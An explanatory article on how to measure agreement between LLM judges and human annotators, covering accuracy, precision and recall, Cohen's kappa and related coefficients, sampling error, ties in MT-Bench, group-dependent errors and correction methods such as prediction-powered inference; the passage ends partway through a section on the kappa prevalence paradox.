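# Measures for comparing automated annotators with human annotators: accuracy, Cohen's kappa, F1, correlation and their shortcomings

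## What is being compared, and the terms used

An automated annotator is a program that assigns labels or scores that people would otherwise assign. Today the program is usually a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots, following written instructions. Social scientists use automated annotators to code political texts, platforms use them to moderate posts, and AI developers use them to grade the output of other models. An LLM used for grading is called an LLM judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) treats the LLM judge as a special case of the LLM annotator, but uses "judge" for both because the term has become popular.

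Researchers who justify replacing human labels with automated ones usually do so by showing that the two match, but many skip this check. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation published from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, but only 16% of that year's papers compared a judge with human evaluation.

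For example, a company may want a model to flag chatbot responses that violate its content policy. Its staff label 1,000 responses as violations or non-violations. Candidate models, called judges, then label the same responses, and the company compares their labels with the staff's. The label a judge has to match is the reference label. It may come from one person or from a panel, a group of people who all labelled the same items. A panel's reference label is typically the majority vote or, for numerical scores, the mean. Panel members often disagree, so a reference label can be wrong.

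### Kinds of label

The company could have asked its staff for something other than yes or no, and the type of answer largely determines which measures make sense. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sorts measures of agreement by the type of data they suit. The table below does something similar for the company's case.

| Kind of label | Example | Measures researchers usually report |
|---|---|---|
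| Yes/no | Violation or not | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1, Cohen's kappa |
| Several categories | Harassment, fraud, self-harm, none | Accuracy, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered ratings | Severity from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, Spearman's or Kendall's rank correlation |
| Continuous scores | Risk from 0 to 100 | Pearson's correlation, intraclass correlation, mean absolute error |
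| Pairwise preferences | Which of two responses is safer | Share of pairs with the same choice, win rate |

Accuracy is the share of items on which the program's label equals the reference. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for the agreement expected by chance, and its weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa but can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. Correlation measures whether high scores from one annotator go with high scores from the other. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise.

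The same ratings can fit more than one row of the table, and the score will differ depending on which row is used. A company with severity ratings from 1 to 5 can treat them as five unrelated categories, in which case a 4 in place of a 5 is as wrong as a 1 in place of a 5. It can treat them as numbers, which assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Or it can reduce them to yes or no by counting everything from 3 upwards as a violation.

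A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a system wins, so it describes the systems and only indirectly the judge. Two judges could both give a model a 50% win rate yet disagree on every pair. Checking whether a judge matches people therefore requires counting the pairs on which both chose the same response.

Some tasks fit none of the rows, such as marking stretches of text like every personal name in a document. James describes a common workaround for these tasks, which is to compute F1 with one annotator's marks as the predictions and the other's as the reference.

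### The confusion matrix

For yes/no labels, most of the usual measures are calculated from the same four counts. The company first picks one label as the positive one, here "violation". A true positive (TP) is a violation that the judge flags, and a false positive (FP) is an acceptable response that it flags. A true negative (TN) is an acceptable response that it does not flag, and a false negative (FN) is a violation that it misses. These four counts form the confusion matrix.

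*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives such counts for two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 samples. The table adds a third annotator, which answers "no" for every sample.

| Annotator | TP | FP | TN | FN | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 784 | 20 | 196 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 848 | 36 | 116 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 917 | 83 | 0 |

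Three ratios follow from these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged responses that really are violations.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations that the annotator flags. Other names for it are true positive rate and sensitivity.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of acceptable responses that the annotator flags. One minus this rate is the specificity.

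| Annotator | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63/196 = 0.32 | 63/83 = 0.76 | 133/917 = 0.145 |
| Judge B | 47/116 = 0.41 | 47/83 = 0.57 | 69/917 = 0.075 |
| Always "no" | undefined (0/0) | 0 | 0 |

Precision and the false positive rate both concern false alarms and are easily confused. Judge A wrongly flags about one in seven acceptable responses. Because acceptable responses outnumber violations eleven to one, those false alarms make up two thirds of everything Judge A flags.

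Judge A finds 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms. Which judge is better depends on how serious a missed violation is and who has to read the flagged responses. Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A, based on balanced accuracy. The annotator that always answers "no" is useless for the company's purpose, so if it scores close to or above the two judges on a measure, that measure is a poor guide to choosing between them.

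Prevalence is the share of items that carry a given label in the reference. For "violation" it is 83 of 1,000, or 8.3%. An annotator's marginals are how often it uses each label, regardless of which items receive it. Judge A applies "violation" to 19.6% of items, Judge B to 11.6% and the third annotator to none. Matching marginals are weak evidence that two annotators agree on individual items. A program that flagged 83 responses at random would have the same marginals as the reference but would miss nearly all the violations.

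Prevalence depends on where the items come from. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had already acted on. If a team tests its judge on moderated posts and then uses it on randomly chosen ones, the prevalence falls by a factor of about thirty.

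### Three questions behind one score

An automated annotator can be judged on whether its labels are correct, whether it could replace a human annotator, and whether conclusions drawn from its labels will hold. These are separate questions, and an annotator can do well on one and badly on another. Studies often report only a single figure, which readers take to answer all three.

Correctness is easiest to establish when it doesn't depend on opinion, as when a program checks whether code runs or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that there is no such check for the quality of a response, and human judgment defines the correct label. A high score then shows that the judge reproduces the reference labels. If the company's staff all misread a clause of the policy in the same way, a judge that copies their mistake will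 score well even though its labels are wrong. James similarly distinguishes reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which is measuring the intended thing. Annotators can agree closely because their guidelines are too simple or biased.

Whether a program could replace a person depends on how well the person does the task. Calderon and colleagues complain that the traditional measures have no established threshold for this decision: "is an F1 score of 0.6 sufficient?" F1 combines precision and recall in one figure. Omar and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold would not help much because individual humans also disagree with the majority vote, so even a human would score below perfect, by an amount that varies from task to task. Judge A's recall of 0.76 would be impressive if a typical member of staff found 60% of the violations, but disappointing if a typical member found 95%.

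Both groups therefore built tests that compare the program with human annotators directly. Omar and colleagues applied theirs to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each model used the prompting technique that suited it best. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. Passing is weak evidence that a program's labels are correct, since a program can be as good as careless annotators and still make many mistakes.

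The last question concerns what people do with the labels afterwards. Often nobody needs the label on any particular response; the company wants to know what share of its chatbot's responses violate the policy. The natural estimate is the share that the judge flags, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out why that estimate goes wrong:

share flagged = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

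The share of responses a judge flags equals the true prevalence only if the judge is perfect or its misses and false alarms cancel out. Judge A flags 19.6% of responses, but the true prevalence is 8.3%. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 2.7%, it would flag about 16%, roughly six times the true share. The same formula applies to win rates in pairwise comparisons, with the human preference rate replacing prevalence.

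Annotation errors can distort comparisons between two groups. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which scatters labels in no consistent direction, from systematic error, such as a model scoring consistently higher than people do or performing worse on certain topics. According to the guide, both can affect later analyses even when accuracy and agreement are high.

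In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer reached an F1 of 0.916, which most researchers would accept, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Crayton then used 300 matched cases to compare a follow-up prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge with a neutral one that asked it to reconsider. The confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8), so there may have been no rise.

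The sizes of these errors are uncertain because the reference labels came from another language model, not people, and the 33.3% rests on only 21 responses. Two other comparisons in the study also kept their direction. The arithmetic is solid, though. Each prompt's net error rate is its false positives minus its false negatives, divided by its number of responses, and the error in the comparison is the difference between the two prompts' rates. An F1 score computed over all prompts together does not show that difference. A mediocre scorer can therefore measure a comparison correctly if its net error rate is the same for both prompts.

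Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models label data for 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and for half with small models. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Better annotation performance lowered the risk but accounted for only 8% of the variation that their analysis could explain. Conclusions were by far the most likely to be wrong when results were close to the threshold of statistical significance. Newer models should do better, but even highly accurate models in the study produced wrong conclusions.

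### What studies report: the case of healthcare

Healthcare gives a fair picture of current practice, because researchers there have adopted LLM judges quickly and clinical experts are available to check them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies, published between January 2023 and February 2026, in which LLM judges assessed outputs such as diagnostic reasoning, summaries of patient notes and counselling responses. The studies generally used accuracy, F1 and kappa for categories, Pearson's or Spearman's correlation for scores, and win rates for pairs. Some also included the judge's cost and running time in its evaluation, which are useful to know but don't measure whether it matches the experts.

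Li and colleagues compared results across studies for the three measures below.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate with experts | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Pearson's or Spearman's correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The table can't be used to rank tasks or models. The lowest agreement rate comes from a task in which the judge chose among four closely related labels for biomedical terms. The highest comes from an ensemble of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Readers also can't compare figures across rows, because the value depends on the measure. One study reported an agreement rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 for the same judge on the same data.

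Measured agreement can vary widely even within a single study. One judge agreed with at least one of the experts on 83% of items, but with the majority of the experts on only 51%. In another study, a model that checked medical concepts reached a kappa of 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 after the researchers altered them.

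## Accuracy: the share of labels that match

Accuracy, the share of items on which the automated annotator's label equals the reference, works for any number of categories. Many papers call it percent agreement or observed agreement. For yes/no labels the formula is

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

Accuracy is easy to interpret. If a judge has an accuracy of 85%, its label for a randomly chosen item has an 85% chance of matching the reference. A user needs to know little else if new items come in the same mix as the tested ones and all errors are equally bad. Pairwise preferences often meet both conditions. Wrongly choosing the first response is no worse than wrongly choosing the second, and Collot and colleagues consider accuracy suitable for such comparisons because the labels are balanced. Content moderation usually meets neither condition.

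### The majority-label baseline

| Annotator | Correct labels out of 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 + 784 = 847 | 0.847 |
| Judge B | 47 + 848 = 895 | 0.895 |
| Always "no" | 0 + 917 = 917 | 0.917 |

The annotator that never flags anything has the highest accuracy. It gets 917 labels right because 917 responses are acceptable. Compared with it, a judge gains one correct label for each violation it flags and loses one for each acceptable response it flags. Judge A gains 63 and loses 133. A judge is therefore more accurate than the annotator that never flags anything only if more than half of its flags are right, which is an odd requirement for a judge whose flags go to a human reviewer.

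The ranking of the two judges depends on treating all errors as equally serious. Compared with Judge B, Judge A raises four extra false alarms for each extra violation it finds, so it is the better choice if a missed violation is more than four times as serious as a false alarm.

The majority-label baseline is the accuracy of an annotator that gives every item the most common label. It equals that label's share of the reference labels. An accuracy figure means little without this baseline. The next table keeps each judge's true and false positive rates fixed and changes only the prevalence of violations.

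| Prevalence | Judge A | Judge B | Majority-label baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.852 | 0.915 | 0.973 |
| 8.3% | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| 50% | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.500 |

Judge A has higher accuracy than Judge B once prevalence exceeds about 27%, although neither judge has changed. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence on prevalence by always using the 50% row.

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 label bills from the US Congress as about the economy or not. On a set in which 10% of the bills were about the economy, the model's accuracy was 90%, the same as the baseline. On a balanced set, it was 68%.

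### Sampling error in a small check

Researchers usually estimate accuracy from a small sample. If the company checks 100 randomly chosen responses and 85 labels match, the textbook 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 78% to 92%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula for fewer than a few hundred items, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes large samples. The formula fails most obviously when all 100 labels match, because the interval then has zero width, as if the judge could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 77% to 91% for 85 matches and 96% to 100% for 100 matches.

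Checking 100 items can identify a poor judge, but it can rarely distinguish two judges whose accuracies differ by only five percentage points, like Judge A and Judge B. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many items.

Rare labels are a bigger problem. At a prevalence of 8.3%, 100 responses contain about eight violations. If the judge catches six of them, its recall is 75%, with an interval from 41% to 93%.

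Published checks can be even smaller. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 27 papers in leading journals that used an LLM to measure a social concept, covering 50 measurement tasks. Researchers who compared the model's output with a reference mostly reported percent agreement or a measure of association, such as correlation. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks. One comparison used 50 posts out of 68,000. The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of items checked. With 50 items, the interval around an accuracy of 84% is about 20 points wide whether the corpus has 5,000 posts or five million.

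These intervals cover sampling error only. They assume that the sample is random, and they don't allow for mistakes in the reference.

### Which items count: ties in MT-Bench

Researchers can also change an accuracy figure by leaving items out. The best-known case is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of LLM judges. Six chatbots answered the 80 MT-Bench questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers and chose a winner or declared a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed. They reported agreement for all votes and, separately, for only those votes in which both sides had picked a winner.

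| Comparison | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human, first question | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| Two humans, first question | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| GPT-4 and a human, follow-up | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| Two humans, follow-up | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

The paper's abstract reports the higher figure, "over 80% agreement", and the same level of agreement between humans. The comparison with humans holds in both columns. The 85% figure is easier to misread because it leaves out 36% of the votes on the first question, and the counts imply that GPT-4 and the humans agreed on only about a third of those. Part of the rise from 66% to 85% also comes from having two options instead of three, which raises random agreement from 33% to 50%.

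Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues ran the same comparison on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 64% of the time, GPT-3.5 54% and an early Claude model 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87%, 83% and 84%, so GPT-4's lead shrank from about ten points to three or four. In a separate test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-3.5 and Claude had changed their verdicts more often than GPT-4 when the order of the answers was swapped. Such changes counted as ties, so leaving out ties removed the pairs on which each judge's own verdict was unstable, and the judges were scored on different sets of pairs.

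Some judges rarely declare ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of queries. It picked the same winner as the human 2,298 times and the opposite one 1,102 times. Another method, which scores answers by the facts they contain, picked the same winner 1,862 times and the opposite one 817 times. When ties are excluded, agreement is 68% for GPT-4.1 and 70% for the other method. Readers can't tell from those two percentages which method is more useful, so studies should report agreement with and without ties, along with the number of items they excluded.

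Accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. In MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with humans on votes without ties rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots grew. A developer comparing two similar versions of a model should expect agreement near 70%, even if the judge's average is much higher.

### Errors that differ between groups

Two annotators with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different items. Which items they mislabel hardly matters to someone who wants individual labels, but it can invalidate a comparison between groups.

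Suppose the company compares two versions of its chatbot. It collects the same number of responses from each, and 20% of each set are violations. The judge finds 80% of the violations in each set but raises more false alarms on version 2, perhaps because that version is blunter.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.10 |
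| Accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| Measured violation rate | 16% + 4% = 20% | 16% + 8% = 24% |

Overall accuracy is 90%, but the automated labels make version 2 appear four percentage points worse than version 1 when there is no difference. The false alarms happen to cancel out the misses for version 1, while version 2 has twice as many false alarms as misses. Collecting more automated labels makes the false difference look more certain. It is already statistically significant with 1,000 responses per version, and it looks beyond doubt with 10,000.

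The same thing happens with numerical scores. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where a model's scores are too high by δ/2 in one group and too low by δ/2 in the other. The average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

The company would need to label about 540 responses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.10. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) reports a similar sample-size problem in an audit of a content moderation system. Accuracy was between 93.8% and 97.3% for all three language groups, but the false positive rate was eight points higher for items of unknown language (2 errors on 12 safe items) than for English ones (4 errors on 46). In a simulation, the chance of detecting a gap of this size was about 11%, so the audit neither established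 a bias nor ruled one out.

Error rates do not always differ greatly between demographic groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's error rate depended on the demographic group of the person whose label it had to match. None of 21 tests on three datasets was significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest gap was still sizeable, with an error rate of 38% for Black evaluators and 23% to 30% for other ethnic groups.

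### Wrong conclusions from accurate labels

Egami and colleagues warned early on that such errors can distort research results. In a simulation, they used labels with 90% accuracy in a regression, a standard method for estimating how one variable depends on others. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Yang and Wang (2026) show in *Benchmark Illusion* that a more accurate annotator can distort a study's estimates more than a less accurate one. They simulated 10,000 patient records and three annotators that marked whether each record mentioned a side effect. The true effect of a new drug on side effects, measured as a regression coefficient, was 1.0.

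| Errors the simulated annotator makes | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the drug, 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the drug, 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random errors pull the estimated difference between the groups towards zero, while errors that depend on the group can bias it in either direction. The second annotator makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the third makes it look more dangerous.

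Yang and Wang then reanalysed two published studies, replacing the human labels with those of eight downloadable models. The first was a trial of a literacy programme in 30 US schools. Human grades showed an effect of 0.44 on essay scores, while the models' grades gave smaller effects, from 0.19 to 0.35. The second study had found that Russian state television credits the country's officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. At least some of the models must be wrong, because their results contradicted each other. The human labels can be wrong too, especially in the second study, where they came from crowdworkers.

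Baumann and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, with an error rate of 31% for the best models. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels, and counted the conclusion from the model labels as wrong if it differed in significance or direction. With GPT-4o's labels, the regression showed an effect in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show an effect, it missed the effect 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall error rate is the average for the two kinds of case, (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%. Completely random labels would have given an error rate of 53%.

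This method probably exaggerates the problem by counting a result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it as a wrong conclusion, though few scientists would call that a reversal. But it may also understate the problem, because the researchers removed items on which the human annotators disagreed, and those are probably harder for models too. On one task, even some combinations of model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

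The same study found that by picking the right model and prompt, a dishonest researcher could use these errors to produce a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Choosing among only the seven best models was enough for 70%. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers publish their full procedure in advance and then run it on the next suitable model released. In their tests on two tasks, about 73% of manipulated results disappeared on the next model. This approach makes it harder to tune a prompt until it gives the desired answer, but it doesn't address mistakes that successive models share.

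### Correcting estimates with a human-labelled subsample

A better remedy is to have people label a random subsample and use their labels to measure the program's errors. Suppose the company has 10,000 responses from version 2, of which the judge flags 24%. Staff label a random 500 and find 40 false alarms and 20 misses. The judge has overcounted by 20 in 500, or four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 20%.

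Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. For a rate or a mean, it is

estimate = average automated label on all items + average of (human label − automated label) in the subsample

The method makes no assumptions about the program, which can be biased in any way. The program's quality affects only the estimate's precision. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by weighting the automated labels according to how well they predict the human ones. In the company's case, the margins of error would be roughly as follows:

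| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 10,000 labels, uncorrected | 24% | ±0.8 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 20% | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 20% | ±2.7 points |

The uncorrected estimate has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong value. PPI++ is about as precise as 850 human labels alone, so using the judge saves the staff about 350 labels. This saving is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from 10,000 automated labels.

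Egami and colleagues developed a similar method for regressions, called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each label with

corrected label = predicted label + (R / π) × (human label − predicted label)

Here R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the item was chosen for human labelling. If people label 500 of 10,000 items at random, π is 0.05, and each error they find counts 20 times because it represents errors on items that nobody checked. Individual corrected labels can look absurd, such as −19 for a false alarm, but their averages are right. Researchers may check difficult items more often, as long as they know each item's probability of selection and it is never zero, but the method doesn't work if they label whichever items are convenient.

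A test of the correction used 100 human labels on each of 17 datasets. In one dataset, a model detected misinformation with 78% accuracy. The uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by nine percentage points, and its 95% interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. Correction removed the bias, and the interval then contained the true share 96% of the time. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. On tasks where the model was right only about 40% of the time, the correction still worked, but the model's labels added almost nothing to the human labels.

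Baumann and colleagues are more skeptical of such corrections. In their tests, mixing human and model labels without correction left false positives at 30% to 38%. Correction lowered that rate, at best to the intended 5%, but could raise the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, less often than any method that used a model. These results do not necessarily contradict those of Egami and colleagues, who measured the size of the error in an estimate rather than whether the estimate was statistically significant. A small gain in precision may not show up in a significance test with limited data. For anyone who already has 1,000 human labels, it makes sense to at least analyze those alone.

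Another approach uses the subsample to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

corrected rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For version 2 this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. A team can measure the two rates once and reuse them for other models, but this can make the estimate worse. If the company measured the rates on version 1 and applied them to version 2, it would get (0.24 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 25%, which is further from 20% than the uncorrected 24%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case with two models that answered biology questions. The difference between the judge's true and false positive rates was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of rates for both made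 the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Each group in a comparison therefore needs its own human labels.

The number of labels needed depends on the precision required. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests labeling 5% to 10% of the corpus, but a percentage is a poor guide. For a corpus of 1,000 items it gives 50 to 100 labels, which is often too few, and for a corpus of a million it gives at least 50,000, which is usually far more than necessary. Researchers can get more out of the same human labels by keeping the model's probability for each category instead of only its top choice, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found can affect precision. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes replacing trusted labels with a combination of at least three imperfect annotators. Such methods must assume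 something about how the annotators' errors are related, and language models may well make the same mistakes. Using human labels for a random subsample avoids that risk, provided those labels are good.

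## Cohen's kappa and other chance-corrected agreement

The annotator that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.917 on the company's 1,000 responses, but anyone could match that without reading a single one. Chance-corrected measures take away the credit for such matches. They compare the observed agreement with the agreement that two annotators would reach if they labelled without looking at the items. Several of them share one formula:

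coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Cohen's kappa and similar measures have the form (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Observed agreement, p_o, is the share of items that both annotators label the same way. It is calculated like accuracy, but neither annotator has to be the reference. Chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement expected if both annotators labelled the items without looking at them. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything lower. The measures differ in how they calculate p_e.

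### Deriving Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. His model of blind labelling is that both annotators keep using each label as often as they really do, but hand the labels out at random. Judge A flags 196 of the 1,000 responses, and the reference contains 83 violations. If Judge A scattered its flags at random, the calculation would go as follows:

1. Judge A would flag 19.6% of the 83 violations, or about 16.
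2. It would leave 80.4% of the 917 acceptable responses unflagged, or about 737.
3. It would therefore match the reference on about 754 responses, so p_e is 0.754.
4. Judge A really matches 847, which is 93 more than expected. A perfect judge would match all 1,000, which is 246 more than expected.
5. Kappa is 93/246 = 0.38.

For yes/no labels, the general formula is p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items that each annotator labels "yes". With more categories, p_e is the sum of one such product for each category.

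Judge B has a kappa of 0.42. The annotator that always answers "no" has a kappa of 0, because its observed and chance agreement are both 0.917. Any annotator that gives every item the same label also has a kappa of 0, provided the reference contains more than one label. Kappa therefore solves the problem that made accuracy a poor guide for the company. It still ranks Judge B above Judge A, as accuracy does, and this ranking also depends on how common violations are.

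### Other models of chance

In the table below, m is the average of the two annotators' "yes" rates.

| Coefficient | How blind annotators would label | p_e for yes/no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each at their own rates | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | All at the same average rates | m² + (1 − m)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for pi, with a small-sample adjustment | Almost the same as for pi |
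| S coefficient (PABAK) | Every label equally often | 1/2 |
| Gwet's AC1 | At random on difficult items only | 2m(1 − m) |

Scott's pi, from 1955, assumes that both annotators share the same underlying rates. Its chance agreement exceeds Cohen's by half the squared difference between the annotators' "yes" rates, so pi is never higher than kappa. The two are usually close. For Judge A, using pi instead of kappa raises p_e from 0.754 to 0.760 and lowers the coefficient from 0.38 to 0.36.

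Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to panels of annotators. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators say "yes" and one says "no", one pair in three agrees. The average of these shares over all items is p_o. Because Fleiss' kappa gives one figure for the whole panel, researchers can use it to see how agreement changes when a model replaces one of the members.

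Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It works with any definition of how far apart two labels are. James writes that alpha equals Cohen's kappa when two annotators have labelled every item with unordered categories. This is a common mistake. As Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, explain, alpha estimates chance from the pooled labels, like pi, but draws them without replacement. For two annotators and N items, this gives

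alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / (2N)

If pi is 0.50, alpha is 0.525 with 10 items and 0.50025 with 1,000.

The S coefficient, from 1954, is the oldest of these measures. It assumes that annotators who label blindly use all k available labels equally often, so p_e = 1/k. For two labels, S equals 2p_o − 1 and is also called PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). This is accuracy on a different scale, so it ranks annotators in the same order. S also depends on how many labels the guidelines offer, even if annotators never use some of them. With p_o at 0.85, S is 0.70 for two labels and 0.81 for five.

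The coefficients give very different results for the company's three annotators:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.847 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Judge B | 0.895 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Always "no" | 0.917 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Only kappa and pi rank the useless annotator last. Its pi is slightly negative because the annotator never uses a label that makes up 8.3% of the reference labels.

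### Weighted kappa for ordered ratings

In 1968 Cohen proposed weighted kappa, in which larger disagreements count more than near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement)

A two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement under linear weights and four times as much under quadratic weights.

Suppose staff and a judge rate the severity of 100 violations as low, medium or high:

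| Staff rating | Judge: low | Judge: medium | Judge: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Medium | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| High | 2 | 4 | 14 |

They agree on 72 violations, are one step apart on 24 and two steps apart on 4. Multiplying the row and column totals gives the counts expected by chance, which are 37.4 agreements, 42 disagreements of one step and 20.6 of two steps.

| Weights | Observed disagreement | Chance disagreement | Kappa |
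|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 + 4 = 28 | 42 + 20.6 = 62.6 | 0.55 |
| Linear | 24 + 2 × 4 = 32 | 42 + 2 × 20.6 = 83.2 | 0.62 |
| Quadratic | 24 + 4 × 4 = 40 | 42 + 4 × 20.6 = 124.4 | 0.68 |

The weighted values are higher because this judge rarely confuses low with high, whereas random labelling often would. A judge whose errors were mostly large would have a weighted kappa below its unweighted one. Weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the study reports its weights, and a researcher who picks the weights after seeing the results can usually raise it by a few points.

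### The prevalence paradox

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways in which kappa can seem to contradict the observed agreement. Both are now called kappa paradoxes. The first concerns prevalence. In each row below, two annotators label 100 items.

| Labels | Both "yes" | Only first "yes" | Only second "yes" | Both "no" | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
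| Balanced | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Skewed | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

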